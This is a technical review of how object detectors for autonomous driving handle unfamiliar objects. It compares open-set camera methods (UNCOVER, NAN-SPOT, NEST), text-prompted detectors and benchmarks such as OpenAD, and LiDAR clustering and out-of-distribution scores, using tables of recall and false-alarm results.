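$$t = \frac{|\,b \cap (g_1 \cup g_2 \cup \dots)\,|}{|b|},$$

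where $g_1, g_2, \dots$ are the annotators' boxes. Suppose a predicted box has an area of 10,000 pixels, of which 4,000 lie on a labelled car and another 3,000 on a pedestrian beside it. The occupancy target is 0.7. If the car's own box has 12,000 pixels, the IoU with the car is only $4{,}000/18{,}000 = 0.22$, so an objectness score based on IoU would learn that this is a poor box. Schmarje and colleagues prefer occupancy because detectors usually localise unfamiliar objects badly, and a badly placed box can still show that something is there. The drawback is that a small box on a car door has an occupancy of 1, so a high score does not mean that the box surrounds a whole object.

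The second addition is an "unknown" class trained on real examples. Two of the four pictures in each combined training image come from COCO or LVIS, and labelled objects in them that belong to no driving class count as "unknown". At test time, UNCOVER keeps boxes that pass the normal score threshold of 0.01. It also keeps boxes that fail it but have an occupancy of at least 0.01, and labels them "unknown".

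The tests use five sets of road images. In Cityscapes, which shows European streets, the unknown objects include bins, pushchairs, bags, wheelchairs, animals and trailers. In BDD100K they are traffic signs and traffic lights. Fishyscapes Lost and Found shows cargo lying on the road, and the Anomaly and Obstacle sets show other unusual objects. The table gives unknown recall in per cent at an IoU of 0.5, counting the top 100 "unknown" boxes per image.

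| Detector (driving images used in training) | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Lost and Found | Anomaly | Obstacle | Known-class AP, Cityscapes | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR (Cityscapes) | 4.9 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 18.7 | 15 |
| PROB (Cityscapes) | 10.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 6.7 | 23.1 | 15 |
| UNCOVER (Cityscapes) | 15.7 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 93.8 | 77.8 | 35.9 | 26 |
| UNCOVER (BDD100K) | 13.9 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 100 | 88.9 | 25.1 | 26 |

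The last row gives recall before Schmarje and colleagues apply a depth filter. In their own comparison, they report recall after filtering, which is 17.9% for Cityscapes and 55.8% for Lost and Found.

UNCOVER's lead over PROB and OW-DETR is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison was uneven because UNCOVER was trained on many labelled objects from LVIS, while the other two were trained only on Cityscapes. Schmarje and colleagues suspect that transformer-based detectors need far more images than Cityscapes offers, which would also explain why PROB and OW-DETR did poorly on the known classes.

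The 84.4% for BDD100K is weak evidence that the detector can find unfamiliar objects. COCO has labels for traffic lights and stop signs, and LVIS labels many more classes on the same photographs, so the detector had probably trained on most of these objects labeled as "unknown". Some of the bins and animals in the other sets were probably familiar too. The test sets are also small. All the recall values on the Anomaly set are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that it has 16 objects, and the values on the other two obstacle sets are consistent with 45 and 181 objects. With 181 objects, the 58.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 66%. The Cityscapes result is the most concerning, because the unknown objects in that set are ordinary street objects, often small or half hidden, and UNCOVER flagged only about one in six.

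Schmarje and colleagues also compared UNCOVER with two programs that mark unusual pixels instead of drawing boxes. The better one, RPL, found 70% of the lost cargo, compared with 50% for a version of UNCOVER trained with COCO instead of LVIS. But RPL processed only 3.3 images per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than four metres between images, compared with about half a metre at UNCOVER's rate.

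They did not count mislabelled unknowns, reasoning that a vehicle may react to an unknown object in much the same way even if the detector gives it a known label.

### UNCOVER's false alarms

Schmarje and colleagues measured false alarms only on the road surface, where every pixel has a label. They report a rate in thousandths, which cannot be converted to false boxes per image. The table shows how removing one of the two additions affects this rate.

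| Version | Recall, Lost and Found | False-alarm rate, Lost and Found | Recall, Cityscapes | False-alarm rate, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNCOVER | 58.6% | 12.6 | 15.7% | 6.0 |
| Without the "unknown" class | 48.1% | 0.8 | 13.6% | 0.3 |
| Without occupancy | 55.8% | 20.9 | 8.4% | 21.3 |

Schmarje and colleagues conclude that both parts are useful, but for a vehicle, the version in the second row may be the most attractive. Without the "unknown" class, the detector keeps more than four-fifths of its recall on lost cargo and has about one-sixteenth of the false alarms. All three versions are within 0.2 points of the original YOLOX's accuracy on known classes.

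The remaining false alarms include the shadow of a tree, which UNCOVER flagged in one of the paper's examples. The "unknown" examples had human labels, so a wrong pseudo-label cannot be the cause. A shadow looks like an object in a camera image. To catch such errors, the depth filter checks whether a box contains something that rises from the ground. From the bottom of a box to the top, the distance to the camera changes steadily on a flat road but hardly changes on an upright object. The filter keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth.

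With depth from a stereo camera, the filter reduced the false-alarm rate on Lost and Found by about a quarter without lowering recall. Depth estimated from a single image seems to work much worse. The column labels for the two kinds of depth appear to be swapped in the appendix, because the figures there match the main results only if the labels are exchanged. With the labels corrected this way, single-image depth lowered recall on lost cargo from 58.6% to 49.2% and removed no false alarms. The filter could also delete a real object that lies flat, such as a plank, though Schmarje and colleagues did not test this separately.

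### NAN-SPOT: objectness from a hidden layer

NAN-SPOT, the detector in *Beyond Known Objects*, leaves the original detector as it is. It takes a transformer-based detector already trained on the 80 COCO classes and reads the features of each box from the last decoder layer. From these it computes the Negative-Aware Norm (NAN), which is the sum of the absolute values divided by the number of positive ones:

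$$\text{NAN}(z) = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{|\{i : z_i > 0\}|}.$$

The vectors $(4, 0, 0, 2)$ and $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ both sum to 6, but the first has a NAN of 3 and the second has a NAN of 1.5. A high NAN means that a few features respond strongly. In the paper's experiments, NAN separated unknown objects from background more clearly than class confidence did, although NAN is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes at the edge of the image.

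A small random forest classifier combines NAN with the class confidence, the size of the box and the box's distance from the image border. It learns from about 400 COCO-OOD images in which people have labelled the unknown objects. Training it takes about a minute, not counting the training of the original detector, whereas the four methods in the comparison needed 140 to 476 GPU-hours.

NAN, the hidden-layer measure, adds only a little to NAN-SPOT's performance. On COCO-Open, the paper's relabelled test set, NAN-SPOT flagged 39.2% of the unknown objects with NAN and 37.4% without it, while PROB flagged 37.6%. Most of the performance must therefore come from the other inputs and from the labelled unknown objects. These come from the same family of everyday photographs as the test images, so a developer would need a similar set of labelled road images. The paper's only evidence on road scenes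 is a few example pictures from CODA, in which NAN-SPOT flags traffic barriers that OW-DETR misses.

### NEST: keeping boxes the detector already has

NEST starts from RandBox but drops its pseudo-labels. Every box that matches no labelled object gets the label "not known", which covers both unknown objects and background. As described earlier, this detector labels most unknown objects correctly but leaves them out of its output, because background boxes score higher and fill the 100 places. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because unknown objects look more like known ones than background does, as a zebra looks somewhat like a horse.

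NEST ranks boxes with a separate score that predicts how well a box fits an object. The training target is the IoU with the nearest labelled object, and the loss skips every box whose IoU is 0.3 or less. A box around an unlabelled deer doesn't overlap any label, so training doesn't treat it as a good or bad example. When Zhang and colleagues included all boxes in the loss, recall on their validation images was about 60%, compared with more than 70% at the better IoU thresholds.

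Most of the gain comes from a much simpler change, which is to reverse the order so that the boxes with the lowest "not known" scores come first. When Zhang and colleagues did only this, unknown recall rose from 0.5% to 37.6%. The learned ranking raised it to 43.5%. Any ranking would miss about 38% of the objects, because they have no well-fitting box or lose it when the detector removes duplicates.

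NEST's lead over OrthogonalDet (42.5% against 14.4%) shrinks to 20.7% against 14.4% in the earlier comparison, where both output the same number of "unknown" boxes. More than three-quarters of the lead therefore came from using more boxes. Across all stages of that benchmark, NEST found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the earlier detectors at equal box counts.

This correction also casts doubt on earlier gains. OrthogonalDet seemed to improve on RandBox, with a recall of 14.4% against 10.5%, but it also output 12.1 "unknown" boxes per image against 5.1. NEST's recall rises from 12.2% to 20.7% when it outputs 12.1 boxes instead of 5.1, which is more than the gap between the two older detectors. OrthogonalDet may therefore be no better than RandBox at finding unknown objects. The fair way to compare any two detectors is to plot recall against the number of "unknown" boxes. All of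 these results come from everyday photographs, and NEST has no results on road scenes.

### What the gains cost

Each additional "unknown" box finds fewer objects than the one before, but any of them could make a vehicle brake. NEST's first 5.1 "unknown" boxes per image add about 2.4 percentage points of recall each, and the next seven add 1.2 each. Boxes in the rest of the 100 places may add as little as 0.25 points each, depending on how many of those places NEST fills with "unknown" boxes.

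None of these papers directly reports the number of false alarms per image. COCO-Open images have fewer than eight labelled objects on average, counting both known and unknown ones. If NAN-SPOT outputs all 100 boxes it is allowed per image, then on average at least 92 of them are duplicates, false alarms or objects that nobody labelled. Bunel and colleagues could measure false alarms in simulated streets, where at most about one in five "unknown" boxes was correct.

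The newer methods lose little precision on known classes. Adding the "not known" output and the ranking to NEST's base detector lowered average precision on the known classes from 63.3 to 62.4, and on other benchmarks NEST was at most 3.3 points behind the best detector. To keep the loss this small, Zhang and colleagues had to correct for the 95% to 99% of training boxes that are "not known". Without the correction, known-class precision fell by 7.5 points on their validation images, and recall rose by only 0.6. PROB may lose more on known classes than its average suggests. In the CODA pictures from *Beyond Known Objects*, its "unknown" boxes displaced detections of clearly visible cars, but this is weak evidence because there are only a few pictures and competitors chose them.

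### Choosing a method

For a camera-based vehicle that needs a fast detector, UNCOVER has the best measured results on road images. If false alarms could trigger emergency braking, the vehicle's developers should first try the version without the "unknown" class, and add the depth filter if the vehicle has a stereo camera. Nobody has published results for that version with the depth filter.

If a developer cannot retrain the detector, adding a small classifier like NAN-SPOT's needs the fewest resources. It requires access to the detector's low-scoring boxes and a few hundred road images with every unknown object labelled. A detector that already has an "unknown" output may not need the added classifier, so the developer can first check whether the detector's final selection discards good boxes.

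NEST suits a team that searches recorded drives for objects to label next. A person checks each box before it is used, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of an annotator's time. Pseudo-labels are worth considering when the training images contain many unlabelled objects of the kind the vehicle must find. The developer should then inspect a random sample of the regions labelled "unknown" before training, because if many of them are shadows and shop fronts, the detector is likely to flag those too.

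## Text-prompted detectors and unlisted objects

An engineer can make a text-prompted detector look for mattresses by typing "mattress", whereas a detector with a fixed class list needs new labels and retraining, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out. Text-prompted detectors learn from very large collections of images and text, but they can still mislabel, ignore or flag an object whose class is missing from the prompt (an unlisted object), even if their training data included thousands of examples of that class.

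### Matching regions to words

A text encoder turns each class name into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The image side of the network turns each candidate region into an embedding of the same length, and training makes the embeddings of matching regions and words similar. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, write the prediction for a region with embedding $e^I$ as the name whose embedding $e^q_i$ is most similar to it:

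$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \text{sim}(e^I, e^q_i).$$

Suppose the prompt lists car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist, and a region around a deer has similarities of 0.17, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.22 to them. Multiplying these invented values by 100, a typical scale, and applying a softmax gives cyclist a score of 0.73 and pedestrian 0.27. If the engineer adds "deer" to the prompt without changing the image or the network, and the region's similarity to "deer" is 0.27, deer scores 0.99 and cyclist less than 0.01.

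In some detectors the prompt also affects where the boxes go. Grounding DINO, one of the most widely used, mixes image and text features and then uses the image features most relevant to the prompt as its queries (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*). Each query can become a box. An unlisted object that resembles none of the words in the prompt may therefore never get a query, in which case the detector ignores it. YOLO-World, a faster design, also mixes text into its image features before it predicts boxes.

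### Two meanings of "open-set"

The paper that introduced Grounding DINO calls it a model for "open-set object detection", and *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for detectors that accept any category name. Here "open" means that the user can add any word to the list of categories to detect. In the older sense, it describes what the detector does with objects outside that list. A detector can therefore accept any category name and still treat unlisted objects as a closed-set detector would.

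Miller and colleagues explain that detectors used to be limited to the classes in their training data and are now limited to the names in the prompt. For example, Rex-Omni, a model by Jiang and colleagues, answers "None" when the prompt names something that is not in the image, but it gives no answer for an object that is in the image and missing from the prompt.

### When the name is missing

Miller and colleagues tested seven text-prompted detectors on 4,952 COCO photographs. They ran each detector on each photograph twice, first with all 80 class names as prompts and then with only the names of classes that do not appear in the photograph. In the second run, every box is an error unless the annotators missed an object.

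The detectors produced between 113,000 and 1.5 million such errors. The researchers applied no confidence threshold, and several of these totals are exactly 100 or 300 boxes per photograph, which suggests that they reflect the limit on boxes. Thresholds also separated the errors from correct boxes poorly, which matters more than the totals. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes, at most 22% of the boxes it kept were correct. With one strict enough to make 95% of the boxes correct, the best detector lost more than half of its correct boxes. The test pairs every ordinary photograph with one in which all the objects are unlisted, so precision would be better on a normal street. The detectors date from before 2024, and none of the images come from driving datasets.

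Miller and colleagues then added meaningless words such as "braxl" to the prompt. The detector can reject any region that best matches one of these words. With 100 random words, one detector (OV-DETR) made 84% fewer errors but also lost 15% of its correct boxes. Another (ViLD) made 27% fewer errors, but its scores became worse at separating correct boxes from wrong ones. The researchers found no design feature that explained the differences, so a developer would have to test this method on each detector.

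### A long list of hazard names

Prompting a detector with the names of everything that might lie on a road helps with the listed objects, though less than one might expect, because each extra name is another chance for a wrong match. When Miller and colleagues gave image classifiers longer lists of names, the classifiers became worse both at naming listed classes and at rejecting unlisted ones.

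Detectors also struggle with long prompts. *ShelfOcc*, a 2025 paper on driving scenes, reports that Grounding DINO missed many objects when it received all the class names at once. When it received one name at a time, it drew confident boxes for objects that were not there. *ShelfOcc* paired each name with a decoy, "sky", and discarded the boxes that matched the decoy. This greatly reduced the false boxes, but the detector has to process each image once per name, or 30 times for a list of 30 hazards.

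The wording of a prompt matters as much as its length. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), a Grounding DINO prompt that listed all classes produced 218 correct and 1,748 false boxes on aerial images, while a differently phrased prompt produced 2,014 correct and 160 false ones. Both prompts missed more than 97% of the 86,558 objects. *OV3D-Bench* (2026), a test of seven text-prompted 3D detectors, attributes most of their failures to vocabulary rather than geometry. It scores every class on every image because the usual protocols hide false detections.

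A text-prompted detector can miss an object even when given its correct name. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) compared four of these detectors on roadside infrastructure in Wuhan. The best, a version of Grounding DINO, reached an average precision of 28.9 at an IoU of 0.5 when given only the objects' names and 83.1 after training on labelled examples. YOLO-World improved from 22.9 to 69.1. A developer who knows which hazards to expect would therefore get much better results by training on some labelled examples than by typing the hazards' names.

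The objects missing from a text-prompted detector's list are those nobody thought to include. The detector labels such an object as a listed class if it resembles one, and otherwise draws no box around it.

### One generic prompt

A generic prompt such as "object" avoids the need to list object names. Mütze and colleagues tried five generic prompts on LostAndFound, a dataset of small items such as toys placed on real roads. They used the 179 test images with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels (about 55 by 55), a confidence threshold of 0.1 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of objects found and the number of false boxes per image, calculated from their counts.

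| Prompt | Grounding DINO, found | Grounding DINO, false boxes | YOLO-World, found | YOLO-World, false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 86% | 10.5 | 12% | 0 |
| "object . animal . person" | 93% | 14.2 | 47% | 3.1 |
| "object on the street" | 91% | 11.4 | 74% | 1.1 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 66% | 8.7 | 5% | 0.0 |
| "something on the street" | 56% | 13.4 | 22% | 0.4 |

Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector trained on COCO, found 21% of the objects with 3.8 false boxes per image, so the best prompts are a large improvement. But "obstacle on the street", the most direct description of what a driver cares about, is a poor prompt for Grounding DINO and nearly useless for YOLO-World. The two detectors also have different best prompts. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, a 2024 study, found a similar sensitivity to the prompt. On one part of LostAndFound,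 Grounding DINO had an average precision of 15.8% with the prompt "unexpected items abandoned scattered along a road", against 38.9% for an older model, MDETR. Both figures use a very loose IoU threshold of 0.1.

Some of the false boxes are due to missing labels, since even a box on a parked car counts as false here. A filter for the drivable area, like the one in ADOS, could remove many of the false boxes. However, the share of objects found is probably higher than it would be for a vehicle at speed, because the test left out the smallest objects.

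Mütze and colleagues also used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes. For some images they combined up to four random dictionary words into one description, producing hybrids that matched no ordinary category. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 84% of these hybrids, almost the same share as for the real items. An object's position affected detection more than its type. The researchers painted random objects at 2,000 positions into copies of the same scene and found patches of road where Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them. The patches remained when the object was always a robot, and they differed between scenes, prompts and detectors. A test with each object in one position can therefore miss a blind spot a few metres away. Real objects may not show the same pattern, because painted ones can look unnatural.

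A generic prompt such as "object" rarely gives an unlisted object a wrong class because it names no specific classes. But it also labels pedestrians "object", so the vehicle still needs an ordinary detector for the known classes. If that detector labels a deer as a cyclist, the unknown object is still misclassified, and an overlapping "object" box does not show which label is right.

Some detectors include a label for unlisted objects. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) adapts YOLO-World on the assumption that unknown objects lie near the word "object" in the embedding space, but acknowledges that some do not. *CODE* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that use a language model to break class names into attributes such as shape and texture. These methods multiply the "unknown" score by one minus the highest softmax score among the known classes. The deer's highest score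 is 0.73, for cyclist, so its "unknown" score is cut by 73%. CODE instead bases the factor on the gap between the scores of the two most likely known classes, to preserve the "unknown" score of ambiguous objects like the deer. Its unknown AP reached 21.7 on aquatic, aerial, game, medical and surgical images, but it has no driving results.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a method that looks for gaps in the area that a segmentation network has marked as road. It uses the names of known classes to discard gaps that hold something ordinary, so nobody has to name the hazard. Its weakness is that the filter may discard an unlisted object that closely resembles a known class.

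Generic prompts do even worse when a model judges whole scenes. *Vision and Language* (2026) used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to screen driving videos for hazards. A general prompt such as "a driving hazard on the road" gave false alarms about half the time, and road debris was among the lowest-scoring categories. Even the most reliable combination of prompts raised an alert on 30% of hazard-free clips.

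### A model that names what it sees

The third approach uses a vision-language model to describe the image, so no one has to write a list of objects in advance. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses such models to search recorded drives for rare events. A fast text-prompted detector, YOLOE, first scans three front camera images for hazards from a fixed list, at a low threshold of 0.15. Three different vision-language models then each receive the images and detections, with instructions to check doubtful detections against the images. A text-only model combines their reports.

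On 108 hand-checked nuScenes frames, the system found 97% of the tagged conditions, and 71% of its tags were correct. For debris, the figures were 75% and 65%. The tags apply to whole frames, so these figures do not show that the system located the object. The results also depended on the fixed list. Without YOLOE's detections, one vision-language model found 81% of the conditions instead of 93%, because it missed distant cones and debris. Guillen-Perez acknowledges that the whole system may miss a faint object if YOLOE does not detect it.

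The full system is too slow for driving. YOLOE takes 0.04 seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, but the individual vision-language models take 8 to 32 seconds and the full system takes about a minute. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres in 8 seconds. Text-prompted detectors are faster, but their speeds also vary widely. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO took more than 15 minutes on 55 construction-site videos, while YOLO-World took less than 2 minutes on the same videos and hardware.

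Guillen-Perez also reports that standard text-prompted detectors often label wheelchair users "pedestrian" or "cyclist" because they look alike. The paper gives only one example and no measured rate. In that example, the vision-language model correctly described a wheelchair user in a traffic lane, but the system's final record listed a cyclist because its fixed output format had no entry for wheelchairs. A system can therefore mislabel an unlisted object that its model named correctly, if any later step accepts only certain names.

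### OpenAD

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) is the broadest test of all three approaches on real roads. It uses 2,000 scenes from the driving datasets Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo. Every scene contains at least one corner case that the original annotators had not labelled. The 6,597 corner-case objects and the 13,164 common objects that already had labels fall into 206 classes. Some corner cases are strange versions of ordinary things, such as a motorcycle under a rain cover. Others are open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires.

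CODA found its candidates with a laser scanner. Xia and colleagues started from the camera images, because a scanner alone cannot pick out a cable lying on the road. They worked in four steps:

1. A vision-language model searches the validation and test sets for scenes with something unusual, and people check its choices.
2. People draw a 2D box around each corner case.
3. For the 3D box, a program groups the laser points into clusters and matches them to the 2D box. People correct the result, or draw the 3D box themselves if no cluster fits.
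4. A vision-language model names the object inside the box, and people verify the name. The model's names were right about 90% of the time.

The search in the first step could bias the test. Xia and colleagues found that vision-language models have difficulty identifying open manholes and fallen wires, so the search may have missed scenes with these hazards.

A detection counts as correct only if both its position and its name match the annotation. The position test uses IoU for 2D boxes and the distance between centres for 3D boxes, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres. To compare names, Xia and colleagues encode the predicted and annotated text with CLIP and require a minimum cosine similarity, so synonyms can pass. Average precision is the mean over similarity thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but recall on seen and unseen classes uses only 0.9.

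The table shows average precision (AP) and recall for selected detectors. Classes are "seen" if they appear in the nuScenes training set and "unseen" otherwise. "Elsewhere" means scenes from the other four datasets. Co-DETR and BEVFusion are ordinary driving detectors trained on nuScenes. GenerateU produces its own object names, while the other text-prompted models received a list of them.

| Detector | AP | Seen, nuScenes | Unseen, nuScenes | Seen, elsewhere | Unseen, elsewhere |
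|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2D** | | | | | |
| Grounding DINO | 8.5 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| YOLO-World v2 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| GenerateU | 9.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 7.3 |
| Co-DETR | 16.2 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 with Co-DETR | 16.9 | 46.7 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 7.2 |
| **3D, camera and laser scanner** | | | | | |
| YOLO-World v2 with box converter | 15.5 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
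| BEVFusion | 15.6 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| GenerateU converter with BEVFusion | 16.3 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

No 2D model found more than about a tenth of the unseen objects. The driving detectors scored zero because OpenAD requires the correct class name, and a detector with ten class names cannot produce the right one for a cement block. Co-DETR may have drawn boxes around some of these objects and labelled them "truck", but OpenAD counts mislabelled objects as missed, just like objects with no box.

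The scoring probably also understates what the text-prompted models found. Their list combined the common classes of all five datasets with two generic entries, "object that affects traffic" and "others", but included no special hazard names. A well-placed box labelled "object that affects traffic" on a cement block would almost certainly fail the 0.9 similarity test, even though it would be useful to a vehicle. The figures for unseen classes therefore reflect both missed objects and objects that were detected but given vague names. Some of the successes must come from names that the other four datasets supplied.

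On seen classes, Co-DETR found more than twice as many objects as the text-prompted models in nuScenes scenes. In scenes from the other datasets, its recall fell from 45% to 26% while theirs barely changed, so its lead shrank to about five percentage points. Text-prompted models are less affected by a change of city or camera, an advantage separate from their vocabulary. Their low average precision comes largely from false boxes on things like the sky and repeated boxes on parts of one object.

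For 3D detection, Xia and colleagues use a small network, trained on the ten nuScenes classes, to convert the boxes of a frozen 2D model into 3D boxes. Adding laser data raised the average precision of the YOLO-World version from 6.3 to 15.5. These scores are not comparable with 2D results, because the 3D test accepts detections up to 4 metres from the object, which is much looser than the IoU test used in 2D.

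Combining the two kinds of detector gave the best results, which is the most practical lesson for a developer. Xia and colleagues align the confidence scores and delete a box as a duplicate only if it overlaps another and has a similar name. Two boxes on one wheelchair user, labelled "bicycle" and "wheelchair", could therefore both remain, giving the planning software the same conflict that open-set detectors produce.

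### What the detector has already learned

Mütze and colleagues list the pretraining data of the models they tested. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO both trained on Objects365, a photo collection with labels for 365 classes, and on a large set of images paired with phrases. Rex-Omni's pretraining data includes BDD100K, nuImages and OpenImages, which are the sources of several tests in earlier sections. For such a model, the "unknown" classes in a standard benchmark may be classes it has trained on.

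Pretraining data can be contaminated with the test images or with the test classes. Test images in the pretraining data inflate the score, and removing them solves that problem. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* uses a version of the pretraining data without the images that overlap with COCO, but the classes remain. If a model has learned from thousands of photographs of dogs, a dog running across the road in a new image is not an unfamiliar object. The model's good score reflects what its pretraining covered, and is weak evidence of how it would react to something new, such as a delivery robot designed after the data were collected.

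When the prompt names the hazard, a test measures coverage, and its results should be reported with a list of the pretraining datasets. To measure behaviour on unlisted objects, the evaluator should leave the name out of the prompt, as in Miller and colleagues' second run, and count how often the detector uses a wrong name or draws no box. Neither test covers objects absent from the pretraining data. Mütze and colleagues' hybrids come closest, but the image generator that made them also learned from web images, so the detector may have seen their parts in pretraining even if the combination is new.

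## Unknown objects in LiDAR detection

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates in metres and a brightness value, and one turn of the scanner produces a point cloud of the vehicle's surroundings. A deer reflects the pulses just as a car does, so software can find it without having learned what deer look like. A clustering program can do this by grouping the points into unlabelled obstacles. A trained 3D detector searches the points for the classes it knows, so it can mislabel or ignore a deer, as a camera-based detector can.

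### Grouping points into obstacles

A clustering program typically works in four steps:

1. Fit a surface to the road and delete every point close to it. Otherwise the road would connect all the objects standing on it.
2. Put two remaining points in the same group if they lie closer together than a set distance, and repeat until no group grows.
3. Draw a box around each group and drop groups with very few points. The box has a position and a size but no class.
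4. Drop boxes outside the area where the vehicle can drive, using a map or a camera image.

The pipeline that preselected CODA's images works much like this. It found far more large rare objects than a camera-based Faster R-CNN did, but it still missed over half of them.

Step 1 can remove flat debris. If the program deletes everything within 20 cm of the fitted road, it removes a plank 5 cm thick. A tolerance of 5 cm would keep the plank, but it would also keep bumps in the road and road points where the fit is off. A fitted plane tilted by one degree is almost 90 cm off at 50 m, so programs usually fit the road in sections.

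Distant objects return too few points for reliable detection. The scanner used for nuScenes has 32 beams, about 1.3° apart vertically, so on an upright surface neighbouring beams land 46 cm apart at 20 m and 1.16 m apart at 50 m. At 50 m, a deer gets one or two rows of points, and a mattress lying flat can fall between two beams and return nothing. The scanner in *DriveOSS* has 128 beams, which narrows the gap at 50 m to about 30 cm.

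In step 2, a grouping distance large enough to keep one object whole can also merge it with its neighbours. With a limit of 50 cm, the two rows of points on the distant deer become two objects. A limit of 1.2 m keeps the rows together, but it also merges a deer with a parked car a metre away. CODA's rule avoids part of this problem because it uses the angle between neighbouring points instead of a fixed distance.

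Vegetation causes false alarms because the points of a bush form a cluster, as those of lost cargo do. Trained networks can have the same problem. *DriveOSS* placed ladders, office chairs, cardboard boxes and similar obstacles on or beside real roads, labelled the scans point by point, and set a threshold meant to find 95% of the unknown points. With one network and the softmax score, the IoU with the true labels was 36% for people but below 0.3% for vegetation, buildings and road, presumably because the score marked nearly all points in those three classes as unknown.

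### What a trained 3D detector does with the same points

CenterPoint, the detector in most of the studies below, divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and computes features for each. It flattens these into a map seen from above and predicts a heat map of object centres for every known class. Each peak above the operating threshold becomes a box. The input includes the points from an unknown object such as a deer, but the object gets a box only if those points cause a peak for a known class, such as pedestrian or bicycle.

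In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) measured how often a LiDAR detector misses unknown objects. They trained CenterPoint on 15 common classes of the driving dataset Argoverse 2 and treated the 11 rarest, including school buses, pushchairs, wheelchairs and dogs, as unknown. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector placed a box within 2 m of 50% of the known objects but only 24% of the unknown ones. On nuScenes, the shares were 45% and 13%. The detector therefore missed at least three-quarters of the unknown objects, although many of them must have returned points.

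When LiDAR detectors do draw a box around an unknown object, they often assign it the wrong class. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, show a bicycle rack and a signboard detected as pedestrians, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.74 respectively. Point clouds contain no colour and little texture, so a detector can easily mistake a narrow upright object of about the right height for a person.

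### Rejecting wrong labels on LiDAR boxes

Huang and colleagues adapted scores from image classification to LiDAR boxes. They trained the PointPillars detector on cars, pedestrians and cyclists from KITTI, then inserted unknown objects into KITTI scans. Some of these objects came from a simulator or from Waymo recordings of diggers and other unusual vehicles. Others were KITTI objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians or that were ignored during training. They kept an inserted object in the test only if the detector gave it a box with confidence above 0.3.

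Every unknown object in this test is therefore mislabelled from the start, and the results cannot show how many objects the detector misses. The paper argues that undetected background objects do not affect the software that uses the detections, which is true of a bush beside the road but not of a mattress in the lane.

The two scores with the highest AUROC were a normalising flow, at 90.3%, and the softmax score, at 90.0%. A normalising flow is a network that learns how likely a box's features are among known objects. Of the objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, the flow accepted 16% as known, against 36% for the softmax score. Of the ignored KITTI objects, however, the flow accepted 31% as known, against 21% for the softmax score. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single score suits every kind of unknown object.

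Kösel and colleagues objected to training on inserted objects, so they trained a rejection score on distorted ones. They take known objects with at least five points and scale each axis separately by a factor of 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 3. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide, 0.6 m deep and 1.7 m tall might become 1.2 m wide, 0.2 m deep and 0.7 m tall. A small network learns to distinguish these objects from real ones using the detector's features at the centre of the box, the box and the class logits. They train the network on annotated boxes instead of the detector's because the detector would miss most of the distorted objects. The detector stays unchanged, and the extra network takes about 2 milliseconds.

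The researchers tested the method on their nuScenes benchmark, which treats the nine categories outside the official detection task as unknown and removes every training scene that contains one. Removing these scenes cut the training data by about 35% but lowered average precision on the known classes only from 55.6% to 54.1%. The validation set has 4,513 unknown objects, of which 3,332 are pushable objects such as carts and bins. Only 37 are animals and none are wheelchairs, so an average over this set shows little about how well the method detects either.

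The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of boxes on unknown objects that keep their known label. The two nuScenes columns show results for two versions of CenterPoint, one that divides space into small blocks (voxels) and one that divides it into vertical columns (pillars). ODIN is a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by a large constant.

| Score | nuScenes, voxels | nuScenes, pillars | Argoverse 2 |
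|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.0 | 70.5 | 86.5 |
| Highest softmax | 44.6 | 46.0 | |
| ODIN | 48.6 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| Network trained on distorted objects | 37.0 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 38.8 | |

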